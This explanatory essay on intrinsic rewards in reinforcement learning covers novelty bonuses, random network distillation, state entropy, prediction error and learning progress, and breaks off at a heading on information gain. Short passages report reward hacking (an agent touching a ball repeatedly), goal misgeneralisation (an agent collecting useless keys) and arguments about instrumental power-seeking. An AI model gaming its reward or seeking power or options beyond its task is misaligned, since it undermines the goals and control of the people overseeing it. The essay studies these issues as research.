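# Curiosity, novelty bonuses and empowerment as training objectives: what goals they reward and whether they build in option-seeking

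## What are intrinsic rewards, and when does a reward depend on history?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number that scores what it does. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a video game, and researchers then call it extrinsic. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the program's own experience, its model of the world or its current situation. Researchers have rewarded programs for reaching places they have seldom been, making wrong predictions, improving their predictions and having a lot of influence over what happens next. They have used these rewards both alongside a task score and in place of one.

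A reward for novelty depends on where the program has already been, while a reward for influence, which researchers call empowerment, depends on which futures the program can reach. A program that maximises empowerment keeps its options open almost by definition. It is less clear whether curiosity has the same effect, and why it would.

### Agents, states and policies

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes a loop. The *agent*, the learning program, picks an *action*. Its *environment* (a maze, a game, a factory floor) responds, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, like a single game of chess, though some tasks have no end.

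Good moves often pay late, so designers score a policy by its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84. The shorter route therefore has a slightly higher return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state.

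The standard mathematical model of this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The position of the pieces on a chessboard is not quite Markov, because castling is legal only if the king and rook have never moved, and the position doesn't show that. If the agent sees only part of the state, such as the stretch of a maze directly ahead, the problem becomes a *partially observable* MDP.

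### Why researchers pay for more than the task

In many tasks the reward is zero almost everywhere, which Murphy calls *sparse reward*. A learner that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. If the only reward lies at the end of one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four options at each move, an agent that moves at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts.

The common remedy is to add a bonus and train the agent on $r_{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus leads the agent to explore more widely, and it may find the extrinsic reward by chance.

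How well a bonus for unfamiliar observations works depends on the agent and the task. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained six kinds of agent to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, and only a successful crossing was rewarded. Without the bonus, the five agents that had some form of memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes. The bonus raised two of them to 56 and 63 per cent. Two older designs gained only three or four percentage points, and the agent with no memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. The bonus led agents to explore the grid, but they still had to remember where the path was. When each step off the path also carried a tiny penalty, every agent without the bonus ended up at zero, while the two strongest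 agents with it still succeeded more than half the time. When the task already rewarded each step of progress, the bonus made four of the five agents with memory perform worse.

A bonus also changes the problem the agent is trained to solve. Murphy imagines a footballing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that an intrinsic reward alters the reward function of the original MDP, and one that never fades may make the final policy differ from the best solution to the task.

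The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to self-determination theory, whose founders used it to describe doing an activity because it is satisfying in itself. The word can mislead here, because a designer still writes the code that computes an intrinsic reward. The reward is intrinsic only in the inputs used to calculate it.

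Four families come up again and again:

- A **novelty bonus** is an extra reward for states or observations the agent has seldom met.
- A **prediction-error reward** equals how wrong the agent's model was about what came next.
- **Learning progress** is the improvement of the agent's predictions over time, and its close relative **information gain** is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its world works.
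- **Empowerment** is the greatest amount of information that the agent's next few actions can carry about the state that follows them, which is roughly a measure of how many distinguishable futures it can choose between.

Latyshev and Panov put empowerment in a separate class from the rewards for model error and knowledge gain, which compare the agent's model with the world or with an earlier version of that model. Empowerment involves no such comparison, and an agent with nothing left to learn can still have high empowerment.

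### When the same move pays differently

Murphy notes that most of the literature assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action, or on those two and the next state. Such a *Markov reward* is a function $r(s, a, s')$ that returns the same number whenever the same state, action and next state come up. A *history-dependent reward* can return different numbers for the same triple, depending on what happened earlier.

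Suppose a corridor leads to a kitchen and a study, and an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it enters each room and 0 for everything else. It walks from the corridor into the kitchen, back out, and into the kitchen again. The first and third moves have the same starting state, action and next state, but the agent gets 1 for the first and 0 for the third. A function of $(s, a, s')$ can't produce this reward, because it would have to give two values for the same input. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, call this bonus the "salesman reward", after the travelling salesman problem.

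The difference affects how the agent should act. When it returns to the corridor, it should enter whichever room it hasn't yet visited, but an agent whose policy takes only the current state as input can't tell which room that is. If it always picks the same door, it earns 1 and then nothing more. If it tosses a coin each time, it earns 1.5 on average over the first three moves, whereas an agent with memory earns 2. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that researchers usually pair bonuses based on visit counts with learning algorithms built to find memoryless policies. They address this by adding the agent's visit counts to its input, so that the state includes the relevant history.

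Whether a reward is intrinsic is a separate question from whether it depends on history. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot that earns 1 for arriving at a desk only if it has already picked up the coffee. That reward depends on history, but it is an ordinary task reward. Empowerment is an intrinsic reward, yet it can be Markov. If the workings of the environment are fixed and the calculation is exact, its value depends only on the current state, whatever the agent did before.

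Rewards also differ in how much history they require. The coffee task needs one bit of memory (coffee or no coffee), and the corridor needs two, one for each room. A bonus that keeps shrinking with every visit needs a counter with no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that no reward machine, their name for a small automaton that tracks the relevant past, can represent such a bonus. Rewards can also depend on different periods of the past. *Episodic* novelty resets with each episode, so the agent is rewarded for visiting the kitchen again in the next one, while *lifelong* novelty counts everything since training began. A prediction-error reward depends on the past less directly, through the weights of the agent's predictive model, which change as it trains.

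### What a goal ranks

An agent receives rewards step by step, but it is often more useful to look at the *goal domain*, the kind of thing the overall goal ranks from better to worse. Having every light in the house off at midnight is a goal about states of the world. Having visited every room is a goal about histories, because the house can be in the same state whether or not the agent has ever been upstairs. Knowing which room holds the charger is a goal about the agent's own beliefs, and the agent might achieve it without moving anything.

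*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals a Markov reward can express. It represents a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. If the ranking obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational preference, some utility function $u$ over histories captures it. One can then always define a reward as the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, when a transition $t$ extends history $h$. In general, calculating this reward requires the entire history. To guarantee a Markov reward, the paper adds a fifth axiom, under which adding the same transition to the start of two histories may change the strength of preference between them only by a scaling factor that depends only on that transition.

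A goal of seeing as many different rooms as possible breaks the fifth axiom. A visit to the kitchen and a visit to the study are equally good, because each scores one room. But if a kitchen visit is added before each, kitchen-then-kitchen scores one room and kitchen-then-study scores two. The difference between the options has gone from zero to one, which is impossible by scaling because zero times any factor is zero.

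The goal domain also matters because saying that a system has a goal is uninformative if the domain is broad enough. For any behaviour, one can invent a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. The online essay *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* therefore argues that calling a system a utility maximiser is informative only once it is clear what the utility is over.

### The formula, the maximiser and the trained agent

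Three questions about a reward are easy to confuse: what its formula depends on, what a perfect maximiser of it would do, and what an agent trained on it comes to pursue.

The corridor shows how the first two can differ. The formula depends on a record of rooms entered and contains no term for keys, but if the study is locked and its key hangs in the kitchen, a perfect maximiser takes the key to get in. Designers can also be wrong about which behaviour maximises a reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a simple environment in which exact maximisers of several well-known exploration rewards pass up their one chance to find out whether an alarm will ever ring. They note that this result concerns optimal policies, not how agents perform in training.

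Training produces a policy that scored well in the situations it met, but several different goals may be equally consistent with those scores. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys in training but more keys than boxes in testing, where the agent went on competently collecting keys it had no use for. The reward formula was correct, and an agent that perfectly maximised it would have left the spare keys alone. This was a toy environment, and Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far trained networks plan towards goals of their own. Whatever the answer, a utility function defines the designer's problem, as *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* puts it in an early formal treatment, and the agent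 need not contain any representation of it.

### Options as a means and options as the reward

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same few things are useful for a wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open. As an example of why survival is useful, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that an agent can't fetch coffee if it's dead.

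The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that because these things help with so many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The objection applies less to a perfect maximiser of a single reward, which has nothing else to weigh, than to trained agents, which may have picked up several goals.

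Tarsney defends a modest version of the claim but notes that, without knowing an agent's final goal, one often can't say which of two options gives it more power. The goal domain also limits the best-known formal result. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that optimal policies for most reward functions tend to head for states from which many goals remain achievable. As Tarsney notes, their setting assumes rewards based on states, so the theorem does not directly cover a bonus for first visits.

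*Option-seeking* means preferring situations from which the agent can reach many different futures. An agent may do this because keeping options open helps it collect some other reward, or because the reward itself measures how open its options are. An intrinsic reward may produce either kind of option-seeking, or neither.

An agent rewarded for first visits and an agent rewarded for empowerment can behave the same way for quite a while. Suppose each starts at a fork. On the left is a single room whose door locks permanently behind anyone who enters. On the right is a hall with ten rooms off it. The first agent earns a point for each room it visits for the first time, so it goes right, where it can earn ten points instead of one. The second agent earns empowerment a step or two ahead, so it also goes right, then stays in the hall, where every room is within reach and it keeps earning reward.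 The first agent visits all ten rooms, then returns to the fork and enters the room that locks, losing access to everywhere else to earn one more point.

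## How do novelty bonuses work?

A novelty bonus needs some record of what the agent has already met. The simplest record is a tally of visits to each state, and the most common bonus based on it is

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, including the present one. The first visit to a kitchen earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The kitchen hasn't changed, only the tally. An agent that has been to the kitchen 99 times and the study three times will earn five times as much for its next visit to the study as for its next visit to the kitchen. After another hundred visits to the study, the kitchen pays slightly more.

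The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average based on $N$ samples shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus is largest where the agent has the least evidence. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) traces this form to Strehl and Littman, who used it in 2008 to prove a limit on how far an agent falls short of the best policy. Murphy lists $1/N$ as an alternative, but it fades much faster. Over the first hundred visits to one state, $1/\sqrt{N}$ adds up to 18.6 and $1/N$ to 5.2. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may stop exploring too early. Neither bonus ever reaches zero, and in a world with finitely many states every policy earns an infinite total over an endless run, so it is hard to say what a perfect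 maximiser would do.

### Pseudo-counts

Counts are not very useful when the agent sees images, because a frame of a video game rarely recurs exactly. Almost every frame has a count of zero, so they all look equally new. Bellemare and colleagues used a *density model* to derive counts that treat similar frames as partly familiar. A density model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible image based on the images it was trained on.

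Their method compares the model before and after it trains on the current image $x$. Call the probability of $x$ beforehand $\rho$ and the probability afterwards $\rho'$. If the model were an ordinary tally, with $\hat N$ sightings of $x$ among $\hat n$ images, the two probabilities would be

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

These are two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives the *pseudo-count*:

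$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.02, and one more sighting raises that to 0.03. The pseudo-count is 1.94, and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ comes to 0.72. If the extra sighting raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The initial probability is the same in both cases, but the bonuses differ because they depend on how much one more sighting changes the model's prediction, which is a sign of how much relevant experience the model already had.

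With a simple enough model, the method produces ordinary counts. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a predictor for four possible observations that starts each tally at one. After $N$ earlier sightings of an observation, its pseudo-count is exactly $N+1$, so the bonus is again 1 on the first sighting and 0.5 on the fourth.

Pseudo-counts match true counts less closely when the observations are images. Bellemare and colleagues tested them on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time, although the model had already been trained on many images of the road. It then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited, because the waiting frames share some structure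 with the crossing frames. By the end, the agent had been at the starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts ranked the two positions correctly but were only a fraction of the true counts.

The choice of density model partly determines what counts as new, and Bellemare and colleagues leave open what determines which images the model treats as similar. The model must never assign an image a lower probability after training on it, and *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

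The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, many traps and very few points. Most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$. The 0.01 prevents an infinite reward for a completely new image. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to travel through 15 rooms.

### Random network distillation

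Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did away with counts altogether. Their method, RND for short, uses the fact that a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. It works as follows:

1. The designer creates a *target* network with random weights and never trains it. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, which has no meaning but is always the same for the same observation.
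2. A second network, the *predictor*, produces its own list, $\hat f(x)$.
3. The agent's intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$.
4. The predictor trains on the observations the agent collects, which reduces its error on those observations and on similar ones.

An observation unlike anything in training produces a large reward, which shrinks as the agent collects similar observations. The program's record of places visited is in the predictor's weights rather than in a stored list.

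Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. Ordinary training also didn't generalise so well that the predictor copied the target everywhere, including on images it had never seen. If it had, the reward would have vanished before the agent had explored anything.

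Predicting a random target avoids a problem with predicting something more useful, such as the next frame. The next frame may depend on chance, and then even an excellent predictor keeps making errors. The random target's output depends only on the current observation, so once the agent has often seen both faces of a coin, tossing it earns very little reward. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks with matching designs, the expected RND error equals the variance among the predictions of a large group of separately trained networks, a standard measure of uncertainty. Real networks are finite, so the result is an idealisation.

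Burda and colleagues first trained agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using the RND reward alone. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and in one run they found 21. Their game scores also rose, although they weren't rewarded for points, because reaching new rooms requires unlocking doors, and the keys are worth points. The scores didn't stay high, because picking up the same objects again soon stopped being novel. When Burda and colleagues combined RND with the game score, agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

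The agents still had trouble with the end of the level. It has six doors and four keys, each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, giving up an immediate reward, and save the keys. Saving a key is a simple way of keeping options open, and RND agents only rarely stumbled on it. According to Burda and colleagues, the bonus did not give them enough incentive. (They were readier to take risks, and often ended up playing around moving skulls and other hazards.)

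Researchers disagree about how much credit the bonuses deserve. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gave every method the same learning algorithm and the same 200 million frames of play. On five of six hard exploration games, the bonuses did no better than occasionally choosing an action at random, and on easier games they usually lowered the score. They did help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the 2016 pseudo-count method matched the newer ones at about 5,000 points. The benchmark is a fair test of the bonus formulas, but a less fair test of RND as Burda and colleagues used it, because it left out their supporting techniques and most of their runs used nearly ten times as many frames. I think the benchmark mainly shows that a bonus shouldn't be credited with everything an agent achieves.

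### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

The bonuses described so far measure lifelong novelty, because their records cover all of training. That is reasonable if every episode takes place in the same world. If each episode has a different map, having explored the top-left corner of one map is no reason to avoid that corner in the next.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two approaches directly ("global" is their word for lifelong). Their bonuses were

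$$b_{\text{global}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(\psi(s))}}, \qquad b_{\text{episodic}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N_e(\psi(s)) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $N$ counts over all of training and $N_e$ over the current episode. The function $\psi$ picks out the part of the state to count, which in the first experiment was the agent's position. In that experiment, called MultiRoom, the agent had to cross a string of rooms to reach a goal. The walls were made of lava, and touching one ended the episode. Only reaching the goal earned an extrinsic reward, and agents with no bonus scored close to zero. Henaff and colleagues varied the number of maps from which each episode's map was drawn, and averaged the scores over five runs:

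| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When an agent trains on a single map, the lifelong bonus shrinks in the first rooms as the agent revisits them, so it moves on to later rooms until it finds the goal. When it trains on many maps, visits to the same position on different maps are counted together, so little or no bonus may be left at a new map's goal position. The episodic bonus resets every episode, so it always rewards exploring the whole map.

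Lifelong bonuses can also work in a world that changes between episodes. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99 with unlimited maps and the episodic one 0.59. Unlike a set of coordinates, a message such as "The door opens!" is a sign of progress on any map. They argue that a lifelong bonus works if the things it counts are about equally valuable from one episode to the next.

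Episodic bonuses can fail when an agent needs to explore different places in different episodes. An agent might face several long corridors, only one of which has a prize at the end, with episodes just long enough to walk down one of them. Every corridor offers the same number of first visits, so an episodic bonus gives the agent no reason to try a different one next time. A lifelong bonus does, because it shrinks in the corridors the agent has already tried. In a similar experiment with one fixed map, the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic one 0.10. Multiplying the two bonuses together scored 0.91 in that experiment and 0.83 on MultiRoom with unlimited maps. Adding them worked less well in later tests, probably because the lifelong bonus fades during training and the episodic one then dominates.

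An episodic *bonus* counts only visits from the current episode against novelty, whereas an episodic *return* stops summing future rewards at "game over". Burda and colleagues used a lifelong record of visits and let the intrinsic return continue past the end of each game. They reasoned that a curious player who loses a life trying to reach a secret room can still find it in the next game, so the only penalty for losing should be the time it takes to get back. Agents trained this way explored more rooms.

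To count positions, the designer must know where they appear in the data. The *elliptical bonus*, which Henaff and colleagues used for harder tasks, doesn't require this knowledge. A network converts each observation into a vector $\phi$, and the bonus is $\phi^\top C^{-1} \phi$, where the matrix $C$ summarises the vectors from earlier in the episode. The bonus is small if the new vector points in a direction that those earlier vectors already cover well. If every state has its own separate direction, the bonus is roughly one divided by the number of visits to the state.

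Researchers have also adapted these methods to language models, which often receive a reward only after a long chain of reasoning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies elliptical bonuses to a model's internal activations, on the grounds that plain counts don't suit such a large space of possible answers and that RND needs extra networks. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a form of pseudo-count to reward unfamiliar lines of reasoning, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists a version of RND among recent attempts.

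### State-entropy maximisation

A related objective asks the agent to spread its time evenly over all states. If $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, the *state entropy* is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s),$$

which is highest when all the shares are equal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues express this as a reward of $-\log p(s)$ for each step, where $p(s)$ is an estimate of the state's share so far. A state that takes up half the agent's time pays 1 bit, and one that takes up an eighth pays 3 bits. A count bonus depends on the total number of visits and shrinks everywhere as the agent gains experience. This reward depends on shares, so an agent that keeps circulating evenly among eight rooms earns 3 bits per step for as long as it continues.

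The entropy of the shares can be measured in two ways, and the best policy is different for each. The first averages the visits over many trials and takes the entropy of that average. The second takes the entropy of each trial's visits and averages the results. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) point out in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that most theory used the first measure, while practical methods work with a limited batch of experience.

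In the earlier example of the corridor between the kitchen and the study, a coin toss decides which room the agent starts in. The agent then steps into the corridor and chooses a room, and the trial ends there. An agent that remembers where it started can pick the other room and visit all three places once, so the entropy of its visits is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. An agent that sees only its current location has an even chance of returning to the room it came from, whatever rule it uses. If it returns, it spends two thirds of its visits in that room and one third in the corridor, which lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. Its average entropy is therefore 1.25 bits. Knowing the time doesn't help, because the agent is always in the corridor at the second step.

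This difference disappears under the first measure, which averages over many trials. If the forgetful agent tosses a fair coin in the corridor, it spends a third of its time in each place on average, so the entropy of that average is again 1.58 bits. Mutti and colleagues show that for the many-trial measure, some memoryless policy is always as good as any policy with memory. For the single-trial measure, there is always a best policy that uses the history and needs no randomness. Memoryless policies generally incur *regret* on this measure, meaning that their expected entropy falls short of the best possible. This happens whenever the best memoryless policy has to randomise, because it then chooses at random where the history would determine the best action.

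Finding the best history-based policy can be hard. With three states there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten states, and about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of fifty. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which is widely conjectured to be false. This result applies to exact solutions in the worst case. The corridor is easy, since the agent needs to remember only one room. They suggest several approximations, such as remembering just the last few states, or training a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

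### What the policy can see

The same difficulty arises for the other bonuses, because the program that calculates the reward has access to a record that the policy usually lacks:

| Bonus | Record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong count | Number of visits to each state | All of training |
| Pseudo-count | Density model | All of training |
| RND | Predictor's weights | All of training |
| Episodic first visit | Places already visited | This episode |
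| Episodic elliptical bonus | Matrix of earlier vectors | This episode |
| State entropy | Share of time in each state | One trial or many |

The policy has no access to the record unless the designer adds it to the policy's input, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues do. A recurrent policy can work out where it has been during the current episode, which is enough for an episodic bonus. If its memory is cleared between episodes, it can't recover a lifelong record this way, so it adapts to a lifelong bonus only through training. Once the kitchen no longer earns a bonus, the agent keeps going there for a while, and updates to its weights gradually lead it elsewhere.

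## How do prediction error, learning progress and information gain differ?

Novelty bonuses fade as a place becomes familiar, but rewards based on how well the agent predicts the results of its actions may not, because a familiar place can still be hard to predict. For example, a cat in a familiar kitchen may move unpredictably. These rewards require a *dynamics model*, a program (usually a neural network) that takes the current observation and an action and predicts what comes next.

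Researchers call most of these rewards curiosity, but they disagree about which ones the term covers. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) applies it to rewards for prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about language-model agents, defines curiosity partly by a reward for the system's own improvement, a definition that would exclude rewards for prediction error.

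### Prediction error

The simplest of these rewards is the size of the model's mistake. One way to measure it is the *surprisal* of the next observation:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ converts an observation into a list of numbers, its *features*. The agent's reward is 1 bit if the model gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if the probability was 1/8, and 0 bits if it was 1.

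The other common form is the squared error, $\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$, where $f$ is the model's single best guess. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that if the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centred on $f$, surprisal and squared error differ only by a scale factor and an additive constant.

Two coins show what these rewards measure. One is fair, and the agent knows it. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, which are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which. For the first flip of either coin, the best forecast is a 50 per cent chance of heads, so either result earns 1 bit of surprisal. After that, the agent knows what the trick coin will show and earns nothing more from it, but it still earns 1 bit from every flip of the fair coin. Squared error follows the same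 pattern. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best guess is 0.5, and each unpredictable flip earns 0.25.

### Choosing what to predict

If the features are the raw pixels, the agent earns rewards for errors about things that don't matter to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where every leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching.

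They divide the things an agent sees into those it controls, those it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and those that do neither, like the leaves. Good features would describe the first two kinds and leave out the leaves. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* tries to learn such features using three networks that train together:

1. An encoder turns each observation into features.
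2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took.
3. A *forward model* takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it. Its squared error, times a constant, is the intrinsic reward.

The encoder develops its features by learning to predict which action the agent took. Leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The forward model predicts only these features, so it can't make errors about anything they omit.

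The method is less obviously suited to things that the agent can't control but that can affect it. A vehicle heading towards the agent does little to help predict the agent's last action, so the encoder may ignore it too. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible weakness. They also compared several kinds of features in agents trained on curiosity alone. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a random, untrained network worked surprisingly well, and the inverse-model features beat them in only 55 per cent of Atari games. A random network has the advantage that its features never change, so the forward model has a fixed target. The inverse-model features did carry over better to a new level of *Super Mario Bros.* with a different colour scheme.

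### The noisy television

Ignoring the leaves helps little if the agent can create noise itself. In the *noisy-TV problem*, an agent can press a button that switches a television to a random channel. Even a perfect model can't predict the next picture. Burda and colleagues point out that the model's expected surprisal equals the entropy of the outcome, so an agent rewarded for surprisal looks for the most random transitions it can find. They add that the same thing happens without true randomness if the model is too weak to learn a pattern or the agent sees too little of its surroundings.

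Burda and colleagues hadn't observed this problem in their experiments on games, so they built a test for it. The agent had to cross a 3D maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned an extrinsic reward of 1 at the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. With an added prediction-error bonus, agents typically learned to reach it every time, whether the bonus used random or inverse-model features.

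Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long enough training. They concluded that randomness can be a real problem for this kind of curiosity, and that future work needed to find an efficient solution.

This outcome is milder than in the thought experiment, where the agent never leaves the screen. The agents in the maze also had an extrinsic reward, so any that found the goal had a reason to return. The paper's curves generally average only three runs, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The failure of the inverse-model features makes sense, because the picture on the screen is good evidence of whether the agent just pressed the button, and representing it would help an encoder trained to predict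 actions.

### Rewards for improvement

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent when its predictions improve, instead of when they are wrong. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write this *learning progress* reward as

$$r_t = \log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_t) - \log_2 p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_{t-1}),$$

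where $\theta_{t-1}$ is the model before it trains on the new observation $s_t$ and $\theta_t$ is the model afterwards. Television static is as hard to predict after training as before, so it earns nothing. The same is true of the fair coin, whose forecast stays at 50 per cent. On the first flip of the trick coin, the probability of the side that came up rises from 1/2 to 1, which earns 1 bit, and later flips earn nothing.

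A real network learns more gradually. Suppose the trick coin has two heads, and successive flips raise the model's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.8 and finally to 1. The learning-progress rewards are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32 bits, which again add up to 1. The surprisal rewards are 1, 0.74 and 0.32 bits, a total of 2.06, so the network gets about twice as much surprisal reward as an ideal learner for discovering the same fact.

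Schmidhuber later expressed the idea in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well can also store data in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it couldn't predict. *Compression progress* is the fall in the number of bits needed to store the agent's history when the model updates. As Viteri and colleagues explain, the old and new models must be compared on the same history. Suppose an agent has stored 100 flips of the trick coin at 1 bit each, and its model then trains on them for the first time. If the model learns that every flip is heads, the record shrinks to almost nothing, and the agent earns nearly 100 bits at once. Static takes up as much space as ever. (This doesn't settle whether an agent could manufacture progress, for instance by encrypting data and later using the key.)

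Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known feasible way to compute learning progress, which was one reason they worked on better features. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) estimates it with a second network, which learns to predict the average error of the previous version of the dynamics model for a given observation and action. The reward is this predicted error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. On TV static, the two are about equal, so the reward is close to zero.

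Hou and colleagues tested the method on *Mountain Car*, a simulation of a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured how many the agent visited:

| Intrinsic reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
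| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The collapse in the last row is far too large to be chance. Learning progress's lead over disagreement is less certain, because each figure is an average of five runs and the learning-progress runs varied widely. Two of the alternatives also explored more than learning progress when there was no noise. RND lost more than a third of its coverage when noise was added. This fits how RND works, because an agent can get used to the two faces of a coin, but random numbers keep producing observations it hasn't seen.

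### Information gain

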